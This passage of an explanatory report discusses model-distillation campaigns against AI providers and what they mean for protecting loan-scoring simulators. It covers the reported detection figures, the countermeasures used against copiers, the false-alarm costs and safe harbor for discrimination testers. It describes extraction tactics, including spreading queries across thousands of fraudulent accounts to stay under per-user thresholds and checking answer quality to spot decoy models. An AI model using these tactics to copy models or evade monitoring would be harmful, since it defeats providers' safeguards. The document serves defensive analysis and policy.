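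OpenAI described a similar case in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026. The operators sought the model's hidden reasoning, the working notes it produces before its final answer. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the activity began on 1 July and rose sharply on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI linked it to a cluster of more than 15,000 users and had stopped it by 28 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI did not say how many attempts succeeded. The article also reports that, according to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed its own customers' requests to Claude through fraudulent accounts during a ten-day period.

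The published totals show how little each account may have done:

| Case | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three campaigns | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Anthropic, relayed requests over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
| OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 4 |

A detector that needs 100 queries from one user would have missed the typical account in the last two cases, at least over those periods. A few accounts may have been much more active than average, but the averages help explain why the providers look for links between accounts.

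All these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the dispute. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence. Moonshot had denied in July that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation. A September advisory from three US agencies, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), supports the companies' general account. It names six Chinese companies and says they had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) since at least late 2024.

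The agencies recommend better detection, subtle changes to the answers that suspected copiers receive, and information sharing between companies. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists their warning signs, which include use around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost immediately. The agencies also suggest sending suspects to a weaker model without telling them, but report that some copiers check the quality of the answers to detect such countermeasures.

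### How well the new defences worked

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its latest safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning that copiers extracted by 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* (2026) adds that Anthropic put the false-positive rate below 0.1% and had banned tens of thousands of accounts. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company restricted how reasoning data could move between accounts, used a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and penalised persistent offenders with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries.

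The whole reduction therefore can't be attributed to auditing. Restricting the movement of reasoning data is closer to hiding a loan model's score, since it withholds the most useful output from every user. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* also points out that Anthropic made the measurements itself, on its own platform, and that copiers may have turned to other providers. Anthropic admits it doesn't know how long the protection will last, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

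### What carries over to a loan simulator

Detecting an extraction campaign late can still help a language-model provider. Someone copying a language model needs a great many answers and wants new ones whenever a better model comes out, so stopping the campaign after four weeks denies them some of those answers. Someone can copy a scorecard with 12 inputs in 13 to about 120 queries, so an alarm the next morning would come too late to protect the model. Auditing has a better chance of catching extraction in time with a large decision tree or a neural network, because copying one takes thousands of queries.

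Comparing accounts is useful only if the lender knows something about them. An anonymous simulator has no payment details to compare, and a copier who needs 13 queries leaves little sign of coordinated timing. A lender can compare users much more effectively if its tool checks each visitor's identity against a credit file. A credit bureau that handles soft searches for many lenders might also notice one identity probing several of them.

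Lenders may get more from their logs by looking for dishonest applicants than by looking for people copying the model. If someone tries ten incomes in the simulator and then applies with the lowest one that passed, the lender can ask for payslips before it pays out. The lender has more time to detect this than to detect copying, because the applicant has to come back to apply. At the European bank whose loan officers re-scored their customers, the unused log of scoring trials would have helped predict which loans would default.

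Auditing could also expose the membership attack that takes 10,000 queries per person. The attack leaves a dense cluster of nearly identical forms, which should be easy to spot, although neither Juuti and colleagues nor Kesarwani and colleagues tested this. An attack that needs only one query leaves no pattern for auditing to detect.

### The cost to honest users and outside testers

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, most alarms can be false, as in membership inference. If ten of a simulator's 100,000 monthly users are probing it, a detector with that rate that catches all ten also flags about 100 honest customers, so a lender that blocks everyone it flags would turn away about ten honest customers for each prober.

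Language-model providers have accepted some of these drawbacks. Clubic reports that Anthropic's filters reject some legitimate requests, that several developers had to change their software, and that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for certain blocked requests even though the customer receives no answer. Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. A lender has gentler options, such as asking a flagged user to verify their identity or phone an adviser.

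People who test lenders for discrimination are especially likely to set off an alarm, because their queries look like those of someone trying to copy the model. The Student Borrower Protection Center, for example, sent Upstart applications that differed only in the college listed.

If the lender blocks the tester, at least the tester knows that the test has failed. Secretly changing the answers, as the US agencies recommend for suspected copiers, would be worse. If the lender altered quotes after the first 20 queries, and the tester submitted all the Howard University applications last, the results could wrongly suggest discrimination or hide it. Anyone the lender wrongly suspected could also receive a false estimate and base a decision on it.

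Stricter identity checks can discourage researchers as well as copiers. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes because copiers often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their systems in good faith. The proposal concerns generative AI, but lenders could make a similar promise to people who test for discrimination.

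Registered access would go further by letting approved testers send queries that would otherwise trigger a block. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* offers a way to limit what they learn, by counting the models that remain possible after each answer. In its example, a tester starts with 1,000 possible models, or about 10 bits of uncertainty, and the audit removes about 5.6 bits, leaving roughly 20 models. A regulator could cap the number of bits each test reveals.

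The paper's hardness proof is a limited safeguard. It shows that finding a small set of bias queries certain to identify the model is NP-complete, but a tester could still narrow the possibilities considerably, as the example shows, and 20 similar models might be close enough for a competitor.

It also matters who keeps the register. If testers have to register with the lender, it knows which applicants are artificial and could give them more favourable answers than it gives real customers. If they register with a regulator instead, the lender could ask about a user only after its detector had flagged them. If the regulator confirmed that the user was an approved tester, the lender would have to leave its earlier answers unchanged and keep answering from the same model.
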